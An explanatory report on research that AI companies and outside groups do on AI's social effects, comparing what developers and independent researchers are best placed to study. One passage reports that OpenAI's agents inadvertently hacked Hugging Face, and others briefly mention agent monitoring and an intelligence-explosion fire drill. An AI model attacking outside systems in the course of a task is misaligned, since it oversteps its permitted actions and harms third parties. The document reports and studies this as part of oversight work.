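# Research by AI companies on the effects of AI on society: what developers are best placed to study, and how outside researchers can take part

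## What is lab-led research on AI and society, and who else does such research?

Lab-led research on AI and society is research that AI companies carry out, direct or pay for on how their technology affects jobs, security, public life and the development of AI itself. It became recognisable as a field of work in the mid-2020s, when the companies with the most capable models began to hire economists and social scientists and publish regular figures on how people use their products. Universities, civil society groups, independent testing organisations and governments study many of the same effects from outside the companies.

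A developer, also called a lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Much of a developer's research on society relies on usage data, the records of what people ask an AI product to do and how it responds. A company gets these records by running its service, and nobody else has them unless the company shares them. Developers also rely heavily on evaluation, which means testing an AI system to find out what it can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network. Evaluation is called first-party when developers test their own systems and third-party when someone outside the company does the testing.

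The problems fall roughly into economic, social and safety challenges, and the research agenda that Anthropic (2026) published in May for its new research institute includes a good question on each. The economic question is how people will become experts if AI takes over the work of paralegals and junior analysts, since many professions train their senior people by giving them junior work. The social question is whether researchers can measure changes in a population's beliefs and writing style caused by so many people consulting the same few models. The safety question is whether AI will favour attackers over defenders in computer security and biology.

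### The Anthropic Institute

The fullest current example of lab-led research is the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched on March 11, 2026. The institute is part of the company. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) described it as a business unit, and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* put its size at around 30 people. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, leads it as Head of Public Benefit, a new title. When the institute launched, Anthropic was suing 17 US federal agencies and the Executive Office of the President, after the government had classified the company as a supply chain risk.

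Anthropic formed the Institute from three existing research teams. The Frontier Red Team stress-tests AI systems to find the limits of what they can do. SiliconANGLE reported that the team had Claude search the Firefox web browser's code for security flaws, then tested whether the model could work out on its own how to exploit them. The Societal Impacts team studies how people use Claude and how it affects them. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page lists the team's work, including a survey of nearly 81,000 users and an analysis of millions of interactions to see how much independence people grant to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each one. The team also uses its findings to change Claude, so its research is part of product development. The Economic Research team produces the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the tasks people use Claude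 for and where they use it.

With the launch, Anthropic hired Matt Botvinick, formerly of Google DeepMind, to lead work on AI and the rule of law, and Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, to study how very powerful AI could change economic activity. Zoë Hitzig came from OpenAI to connect the economic research to the training of models. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from September, is an early product of this work. It models an economy where AI automates a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers have to search for jobs in other occupations. Given an assumed path of AI capabilities, the model projects output, wages and unemployment up to 2030. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and raises unemployment by a tenth of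 a percentage point.

Anthropic has a Public Policy team, led by Sarah Heck, whose staff and responsibilities are separate from the Institute's. The company expanded that team on the day it launched the Institute. The team is responsible for subjects on which Anthropic already "has defined priorities and perspectives", including export controls, infrastructure investment and the transparency of AI models. The Institute's job is to report what the company is learning and to work with people outside it.

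The May agenda has four areas. Under "economic diffusion", Anthropic asks who adopts AI and how that affects firms. For example, it asks what happens to an industry if three people can do what once took 300. It also asks whether AI companies, working with governments, could slow or speed the spread of AI sector by sector, much as a central bank adjusts interest rates. "Threats and resilience" covers dual-use abilities, which can serve harmful as well as useful ends. Here Anthropic asks, among other things, whether AI makes surveillance cheaper and what equivalent of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow would be needed in a crisis over AI.

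"AI systems in the wild" covers everyday contact between people and AI systems. One question is how far Claude's "constitution", the document setting out the values Anthropic wants the model to have, influences the model's behaviour after release. Another is whether the law on abandoned ships holds lessons for AI agents that run with no human in charge. A third is what tools or transparency rules would let people outside the AI companies study real-world use. The last area, AI-driven R&D, covers research and development carried out largely by AI systems, including the development of new AI. Anthropic wants ways to measure how fast such work is going. It also wants to know how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better successors, and who should have the power to slow such an explosion down.

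Anthropic has promised to publish three things in particular:

- more detailed figures from the Economic Index, and more often, as an early warning of disruption in the labour market;
- research on which parts of society most need investment to withstand new security risks from AI;
- more information on how far AI tools have sped up Anthropic's own work.

The agenda gives no dates for these, apart from a commitment to monthly results from a survey of how people see AI affecting their work. Anthropic also says the Institute will influence the company's decisions, including how it releases its technology.

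One intended reader of the research is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. When Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, was joining the Trust, it described the trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. Anthropic developed the agenda with the Trust and expects the Institute's work to become an important input to the trustees' deliberations. This expectation gives the trustees no stated duty to act on the Institute's findings. The trustees also comment publicly in a closing section of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's yearly assessment of itself against its charter.

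### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's nearest counterpart is its Economic Research team, which has a narrower subject. In October 2024, OpenAI appointed Ronnie Chatterji as its first chief economist, to lead research on AI's economic effects and on how to spread the benefits widely (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI's job notice *Senior Economist* suggests that the team studies how jobs are changing, how investment in AI affects growth, what separates the uses of AI that matter from those that don't, and which measures capture AI's economic value.

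In one study, the team worked with the Harvard economist David Deming to analyse 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI called it the most comprehensive study of consumer use at the time. OpenAI now publishes a regular series called Signals, which sorts messages by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, wants something done, or is just expressing a view or feeling. The October update, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), draws on a sample of messages sent from July 2024 to September 2026 from accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. It excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so OpenAI warns that the figures probably understate business and technical use. A separate series covers organisations.

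OpenAI lists several outside researchers who work with the team, including three part-time "economists in residence", from Northwestern, Carnegie Mellon and the Wharton School, and three visiting doctoral students. In June OpenAI (2026) opened an Economic Research Exchange, where academics propose projects that use OpenAI's tools and data, and it has since named fourteen researchers or small teams. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, is planning its own Econ Lab. In the notice *Head of Econ Lab*, the Foundation says it expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year across four fields. One is jobs and economic impact, and another is what it calls AI resilience, where OpenAI lists the effects of AI on children and young people among the first concerns.

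Google divides the work between its AI & Economy Research Program and Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. The Program's largest product is ATLAS, a study of how people use Google's AI. *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026) introduced the first version in July. It draws on 15 million interactions with the Gemini app, the AI Mode of Google's search engine and the service programmers use to build on Gemini. Google's staff remove personal details, cut the link to the underlying user logs, summarise the text, and then merge the summaries into groups that each represent several users. A Google DeepMind tool called OCTO does the grouping. Iscenko and Strand acknowledge that ATLAS leaves out the AI features in Google's office software, the AI Overviews in its search results, its products for businesses, and coding agents.

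According to Google's *AI & Economy Research Program* page, the MIT labour economist David Autor holds a three-year fellowship with the Program, and its advisers, whom Google describes as independent, are Michael Spence, Diane Coyle and Mohamed El-Erian. Coyle and Autor also contributed to the ATLAS report. Google DeepMind employs economists too, including Alex Imas, whom the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced as its Director of AGI Economics and a professor at the University of Chicago. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) In the job notice *Research Scientist, Social Sciences, Post-AGI Research* (2026), Google DeepMind also seeks researchers to study how AGI could affect political institutions, law and human relationships, and to build ways of measuring those effects.

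Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which the company calls its "flagship think tank", is part of its AI for Good Lab. The institute brings together outside scholars and Microsoft specialists to study work, education and productivity. Frank Nagle, Microsoft's Chief AI Economist, works there and is also a research scientist at MIT.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic look at what people do with their own products, while Microsoft's regular publication estimates how many people use generative AI from any company. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) starts with telemetry, the data that Microsoft's software sends back about its own operation, and adjusts for each country's population, its internet access and the market share of different devices and operating systems. It estimates that 17.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3%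 a quarter earlier. The figure depends heavily on these adjustments, and Microsoft says that the metric is imperfect. Microsoft Research's *Societal AI* describes the work of a second group, at Microsoft Research Asia, which has spent nearly a decade studying the effects of AI on education, labour and governance, and the problem of holding AI systems to account.

It is less clear whether Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers publish comparable work.

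### Universities, civil society, evaluators and governments

University researchers have training in research methods and, if they hold tenure, jobs that do not depend on what they find. They can run surveys and experiments, and many can apply to use government records on employment and earnings, which include people who never use AI products. But they mostly lack data on how people use AI. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says this data sits with "a handful of labs". Outsiders can read the companies' analyses, which often address the companies' own questions, or use public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use. Universities also have far less computing power than the developers. Some researchers, including Imas, Nagle and OpenAI's economists in residence, hold posts at both universities and AI companies.

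Some research groups, such as Epoch AI, sit outside both universities and companies. Epoch AI collects public data on computing power, investment and the capabilities of models. In June 2026 its researchers proposed a catalogue of the tasks that make up AI research, to track how many of them AI has taken over. Its *Economic impact of AI* page includes an estimate that the AI boom has doubled the share of US economic output that goes into computing infrastructure. Such work doesn't require a company's permission, but Epoch AI has to rely on disclosure or inference for anything that happens only inside a company.

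Civil society groups include labour unions, consumer organisations, digital rights campaigners and charities. Their particular strength is contact with the people AI affects. A union hears from members whose work has changed, and a children's charity hears from parents, often before these problems appear in statistics. Many have the trust of the people they represent, which a technology company would find hard to earn. Few have the money or technical staff to test an advanced AI model, and they have no right to see a company's records, though they can sometimes get documents by going to court.

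Independent evaluators are organisations that specialise in third-party evaluation. One is METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems perform long tasks on their own. Others are Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names all four as assessors now working inside the company. Evaluators have technical skill that most universities and government departments would struggle to match. However, they need the developer's consent to evaluate unreleased models and internal systems, and they cannot compel it. Few people outside the field have heard of them, so their findings reach the public mostly through journalists and AI companies.

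Governments have set up specialist institutes, notably the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic names both, along with METR, among the organisations that have tested its models. Fortune (2025) reported that Google DeepMind and the UK institute were expanding their joint research, in part to develop ways of monitoring the reasoning steps a model writes out before answering. These arrangements depend on the companies' cooperation, but the two countries' legislatures can pass laws requiring a company to hand over information, which no university, charity or evaluator can do.

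Governments also run the statistical offices and tax authorities, whose records of employment, wages and prices cover whole economies. Economists can use those records to see that hiring in an occupation has fallen, but they contain very little about what workers in that occupation were using AI to do. The records also arrive slowly, and governments act on them even more slowly. Anthropic says in its agenda that AI capabilities advance in months, while regulators and insurers take years to respond.

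## Which problems are AI developers best placed to study?

AI developers are best placed to study problems that require models or records nobody else has, or experiments nobody else can run. The argument goes back to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where the company wrote that fast progress in science and engineering is hard "without close contact with our object of study". For AI safety, Anthropic took this to mean working with the most capable models of the day, which it called a major reason for the company's existence.

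Anthropic gave four reasons why smaller models aren't enough for this research. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having two models debate a question in front of a judge, only work with large models. Researchers also need to see whether a method keeps working as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will have to come from studying them. Anthropic acknowledged that building such models to study them may also speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

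In its 2026 agenda, Anthropic wrote that the "same logic applies" to research on AI's effects on security, the economy and society. This is a bigger claim than the original one, because safety research studies the model, which runs on computers the developer controls. Most of what researchers need to study about jobs or public opinion happens outside those computers. A developer may be able to see that a paralegal asked Claude to summarise a contract, but it can't see whether the law firm hires another paralegal next year. So the argument has to be tested problem by problem, starting with what a developer has.

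### What developers have that outsiders lack

When Anthropic launched its institute, it said the staff would have information that "only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". Part of this information comes from access to models before release. The scores of models that Anthropic was using only internally make it much harder to argue that AI has kept improving at its old rate, apart from one jump when Anthropic produced its Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could argue this. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

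Developers are also well placed to study how people use their products, because they hold the usage data. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. One aim was to learn whether people with no formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. A university that recruited a few hundred people and watched them try would learn more about each person, but it couldn't observe ordinary use on anything like this scale. Usage data is much less useful for forecasting what will happen to jobs.

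Developers are also among the earliest and heaviest users of their own products. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 people at length and examined internal records of how staff used Claude Code. A company can study how its staff use a model before customers have access to it, and can compare what employees say with what they did. But people who build AI know the tools unusually well and many believe in the product, so their experience may be a poor guide to how AI affects work in a hospital or an insurance office.

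Developers can also change a model or product and measure the effect. To find out whether a passage in Claude's constitution affects the model's behaviour, Anthropic could train one version with the passage and one without, then give both the same tasks. It could also change a feature for some users and compare them with the rest. Outside researchers can test a finished model as often as their budget allows, but they usually can't tell which part of the training produced the behaviour they see.

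Finally, developers often learn about incidents early and in more detail than anyone else. In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later published its own account, in which it conceded that it could have reacted sooner. The victim of such an attack can examine its own servers, but the developer has the records of what the models were doing and "thinking" beforehand. METR has since published a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

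### A test for any problem

Four questions help to decide whether a problem belongs with a developer:

- Does the answer depend on information only the developer has?
- Can the developer share that information safely?
- Can only the developer run the experiment?
- How much does the company gain from one answer?

If a problem requires neither a developer's private information nor an experiment only the developer can run, the developer has no special advantage, and outsiders should lead because they have less at stake. If it requires private information that the developer can safely share, outsiders can do the study once they have the data. The developer has to do at least part of the work itself when it can't share the information or when nobody else can run the experiment. The more the developer stands to gain from a result, the more outside checking the result needs before anyone relies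 on it.

Developers can't safely share everything with outside researchers. Users' conversations are private, some technical details would help rival developers, and some findings would help criminals. Privacy may be the easiest of these problems to deal with. Anthropic has let outside groups analyse about 250,000 conversations through Anthropic Insights, a tool that turns conversations into grouped counts without showing researchers the conversations themselves. No similar tool lets researchers study a method of breaking into computers without revealing the method.

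Six questions from Anthropic's agenda give quite different results.

AI developers are best placed to study how fast AI-driven R&D is going. The evidence is in a developer's internal records and unreleased models, and only the developer can compare work done with and without its newest model. The company can share totals, but the details might help competitors go faster. It also has a large stake in the answer, so outside researchers should check the work from inside the company.

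**Does AI favour attackers or defenders in computer security?** This question needs both AI developers and outside researchers. Developers are the first to know what a new model can do. *When AI builds itself*, an article Anthropic published in June 2026, reported that the company's Mythos Preview model had found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks. Details of such flaws are dangerous to share before they are repaired. But the article also said that the bottleneck had moved to repairs. Their speed depends on thousands of software makers and their customers, and AI developers have no special knowledge of it. A developer would also find it easier to justify releasing a model if the answer were "defenders".

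**How much does Claude's constitution influence its behaviour after release?** Only Anthropic can vary Claude's training, and it can publish the results with little risk. Anyone can test the released model, so outsiders can check the company's conclusions. They have good reason to do so, because Anthropic would like customers to believe that the constitution works.

**Does shared use of a few models change people's beliefs and writing?** Chat records would help answer this, but each developer has only its own, and none knows much about people who don't use AI. University researchers can compare published writing over many years and run an experiment in which some people use a chatbot and others don't. They should lead this research, with data from several companies.

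**How will people become experts if AI does the junior work?** The answer depends on hiring, training and promotion over many years, and employers, professional bodies and statistical offices have most of the relevant records. A developer can report, in aggregate, which junior tasks its customers hand over to AI. A reassuring answer would help the developer sell AI to employers, which is another reason for outside researchers to lead.

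**Who should be able to slow down an intelligence explosion?** Developers know where in the process someone could intervene, for example by cutting off computing power to a training run, and they should explain this to governments. But who should have the power to intervene is a political question, and developers that answer it are proposing who should regulate them.

| Question | Needs private information? | Safe to share? | Only a developer can run it? | Company's gain from one answer | Best placed |
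|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI-driven R&D | Yes | Partly | Yes | High | Developer, with outside checks |
| Attackers or defenders | Partly | Often not | Partly | High | Both together |
| Influence of the constitution | Yes | Mostly | Yes | High | Developer, then outside tests |
| Beliefs and writing | Partly | In grouped form | No | Moderate | Outsiders, with company data |
| Training of future experts | Little | In grouped form | No | Moderate | Outsiders |
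| Power to slow AI down | Only the technical part | Mostly | No | Very high | Governments and the public |

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and offered internal figures instead. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI.

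Anthropic itself thought these numbers overstated productivity. More lines of code don't mean proportionally more research, and people are poor judges of their own speed. METR had already criticised an earlier survey by the company. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR said the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

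Outside researchers can still analyze a rough number once it is public. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to work out what the eightfold rise in code would imply if each line were as good as before. All of the models implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with the assumptions.

In September, Anthropic published a more systematic method in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It proposed three measures: how much of AI R&D AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The most important is the first, for which Anthropic created an index of R&D automation. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, described how it works:

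1. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks in model development.
2. It organised these into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the most detailed level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved.
4. A separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI at all, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone.

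At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic calls this AI "leading" the work, and estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work reached at least the level of collaboration between people and AI. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

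The other two measures cover the monitoring of AI agents and the use of computing power. Anthropic's real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August. The company also examined how it divided its computing power during one week in July. It warned that this split does not directly measure its effort on safety, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a new model.

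The main weakness of the 26% figure is that Anthropic's own models did the rating. A separate Claude acts as the judge, so no model grades its own report, but the two models come from the same company and may well share the same biases. If Claude tends to overestimate how much of a piece of work AI did, both the report and the judge's rating could push the figure up. Roughly two-thirds of the work was rated at or above "collaboration" but below "leading", so a slightly more lenient judge could move a lot of it into "leading". Anthropic could test for this by having outside experts rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

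A share of work is also different from a gain in speed. If the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude does its part instantly while people do the rest at their old pace, the whole job takes 74% as long as before, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other work. It could be smaller if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run.

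METR tried to measure the speed more directly by looking at how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They did about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

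METR concluded that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated what its models could do. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but said this was very uncertain.

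This is better evidence on speed than the automation index, since it doesn't depend on Claude's assessment of its own contribution. But readers can't examine much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

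### The weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so any mathematician could in principle have found them, but the people who did had access to the newest models.

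The companies had told the US government first, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. They also said they were moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

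Part of the story was public before the statement. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on December 2, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to the new standards faster, and eight technology companies backed the call the same day. In one of the reactions Tsai (2026) collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details.

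In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) called the first warnings chaotic and reported that even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Anthropic had added to the confusion by announcing a different result on November 30, a theoretical attack on the newer standards. Independent cryptographers considered that attack impractical.

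The four-part test gives a clear result for the discovery itself. The information came from models that only the developers had, and nobody else could run the same tests. Sharing the methods widely would have helped attackers, though the companies could share them with governments. The companies' gain is harder to judge, because finding a flaw that experts had missed is good publicity for a model but also raises questions about whether the model is safe to release.

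The need for secrecy depends on the finding. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two other attacks, one on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and one on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and outside cryptographers could study both. In December, most outside experts had nothing to examine and had to rely on the two companies and on governments. There was some corroboration, since two competitors had made discoveries separately and British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed.

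The developers' advantage here is mainly a head start. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that American companies are not the only ones doing this research, and they tested their models early partly to give defenders time to act. Developers have no special advantage in working out what defenders should do with that time, because banks, software makers and governments know far more about their own systems and how to replace the cryptography in them.

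### The best-informed party is also the most interested

The main objection to developers studying these problems is that the company with the best information also has the most to gain or lose. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, cited Financial Times figures of $65 billion for Anthropic's annualised revenue in July and more than $40 billion for OpenAI's. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described them as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe.

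A company's interests can affect what people learn even if it invents nothing, because it chooses which numbers to publish, when to publish them and how to word the conclusion. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

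The wording mattered because Anthropic had set a threshold for acceleration to serve as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed that threshold.

Readers can't correct for a company's interests just by marking its numbers up or down. A high estimate of AI-driven R&D may both impress investors and alarm regulators. It also supports the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. It isn't obvious which of these interests would most influence a given report.

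The reply to the objection is that it's a reason for outside checks, which wouldn't remove the developer's advantage. If developers stopped studying the speed of their own research, no neutral party could take over, because the records would still be inside the companies. METR found the difference between the two versions of the August report because Anthropic let it read both. Anthropic now plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor figures such as the 26%, with access similar to that of its internal risk staff.

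This reply is convincing for problems like the speed of AI research, where there's no substitute for the developer's data. It doesn't justify developers leading research on the training of future experts, where others have better data and less to gain. Checks are also less useful to the public when the checker is allowed to publish only part of what it saw. Readers of METR's assessment can see its estimate and the range around it, but they have to trust METR about most of the evidence that persuaded it.

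## Which problems are better studied outside the companies?

Outside researchers should usually lead when a problem spans many companies' products, requires data on people who don't use those products, depends on value questions that a company has no standing to settle, or matters too much to the company's business. A developer with a strong business interest in a problem can still study it when the evidence exists only inside the company, as with the speed of its own research.

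### Four reasons for outsiders to lead

Each developer sees only how people use its own products. Someone might ask ChatGPT about a rash, check the answer with Claude and then read an AI summary in a search engine, and no company would have a record of all three. Developers can test one another's models, but readers would have good reason to doubt a ranking in which the company that paid for the test came first.

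Many of the people AI affects never use it. A translator may lose work because clients have switched to a chatbot, and the chatbot's records won't show this. Economists can look for such losses in payroll data. Usage data also leave out the people who label training data and screen violent material. Many of them work for contractors, so they don't appear in the developers' staff records either.

Other questions depend on values. Research can estimate how many jobs a technology will remove, but deciding how many losses are acceptable involves a value judgement, as does deciding what to count as harm. *Social Science Is Necessary for Operationalizing Socially Responsible Foundation Models* (Davies, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI researchers are well placed to design technical fixes, while social scientists are better suited to study how a technology shifts power and what effects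 it will have. It also criticises the common practice of training models on the ratings of hired annotators and calling the result "human values", when values differ widely between people and cultures. This is mostly an argument about expertise, which a company can gain by hiring social scientists, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind have. But hiring them doesn't give the company a mandate from the people its decisions affect.

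Finally, a company may have too much at stake to study a problem itself. The logs that would show whether a chatbot manipulates its users could also be evidence against the company in court, so the easiest way for the company to protect itself is not to do the study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) called companies' secrecy about such logs "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure".

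Companies build and update their models and can see how they behave after release. That is a good reason to make companies publish what they know, but a weaker reason to let them run the research, because a company that knows how its model behaved still doesn't know what happened to the person who took the model's advice. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* argues instead that companies must take the lead in assessing the effects of their models after release. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with civil society groups, praises the Anthropic Economic Index as an example, but concedes that such work is still the exception and that companies can't do it alone.

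### How the work is divided now

Developers publish little about the social effects of their models. The most thorough evidence is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which examines 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the 248. The paper covers seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

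They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report got 0 if it didn't mention the subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. They also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, five of them at for-profit companies and the others at nonprofits, universities and a civil society group.

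Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations scored 2.64. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers chose their sources. They searched for outside work on each subject and kept only peer-reviewed papers, so a paper with nothing to report was unlikely to be included. They included developers' release reports regardless of what the reports contained. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the test was. Still, the gap was large for most subjects, and the interviews help to explain it.

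Environmental reporting has fallen the most, from an average score of 2.0 for the five models in the sample from the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the third quarter of 2025. One company employee said that the environment had "become a touchy subject" and that companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Reporting on bias also declined, though less steadily. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models, including the first two versions of Llama, but only vaguely for the most recent release in the sample. Another company employee said bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate.

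Outside researchers do better at studying bias, sensitive content and unequal performance, which they can test by putting questions to a finished model. But they mostly test popular American models and, to a lesser extent, Chinese ones, so models from elsewhere get much less scrutiny.

Outsiders who test a model can't find out where its training data came from, how much energy its training used or who moderated its content. Only developers can report these things with authority, and they often don't. Just 8% of their release reports covered data and moderation labour, and outside evaluators had almost nothing to add. Some of this is hard to measure, but the earlier environmental reports show that companies can publish such information when they want to. One interviewee said companies often run social evaluations only if these "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or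 if regulation forces us".

Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust or inequality. The best guide to who studies these effects is the work of Strauss and colleagues, who collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into categories, then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with the risks of AI in everyday use. They divided the credit for shared papers, so a paper with half its authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

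| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |
| All papers on generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |

Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' were on these subjects. The companies concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developer intends. None of the papers on behaviour, from companies or universities, dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. The companies' choice of subjects matters well beyond their own research, because other researchers cited their papers about 120,000 times, compared with 79,000 times for the universities'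 much larger output.

Factual and coding errors are the exception. Companies wrote nearly as many papers on them as universities did, despite publishing far fewer papers overall. Wrong answers drive customers away, so companies have a commercial reason to study them. Excluding papers on these errors, the shares would be roughly 3% for companies and 5% for universities.

The figures are better for comparing the two groups than for measuring how much research exists. The search for medical papers, for example, used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients. The data also end before the launch of the Anthropic Institute and other recent company programmes. The universities' 6% is itself low. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of access to data from AI products in use, but universities could also have run their own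 experiments.

### An experiment on persuasion

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether AI is more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June, reports four studies with 6,923 participants and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers registered their plans publicly before collecting the data.

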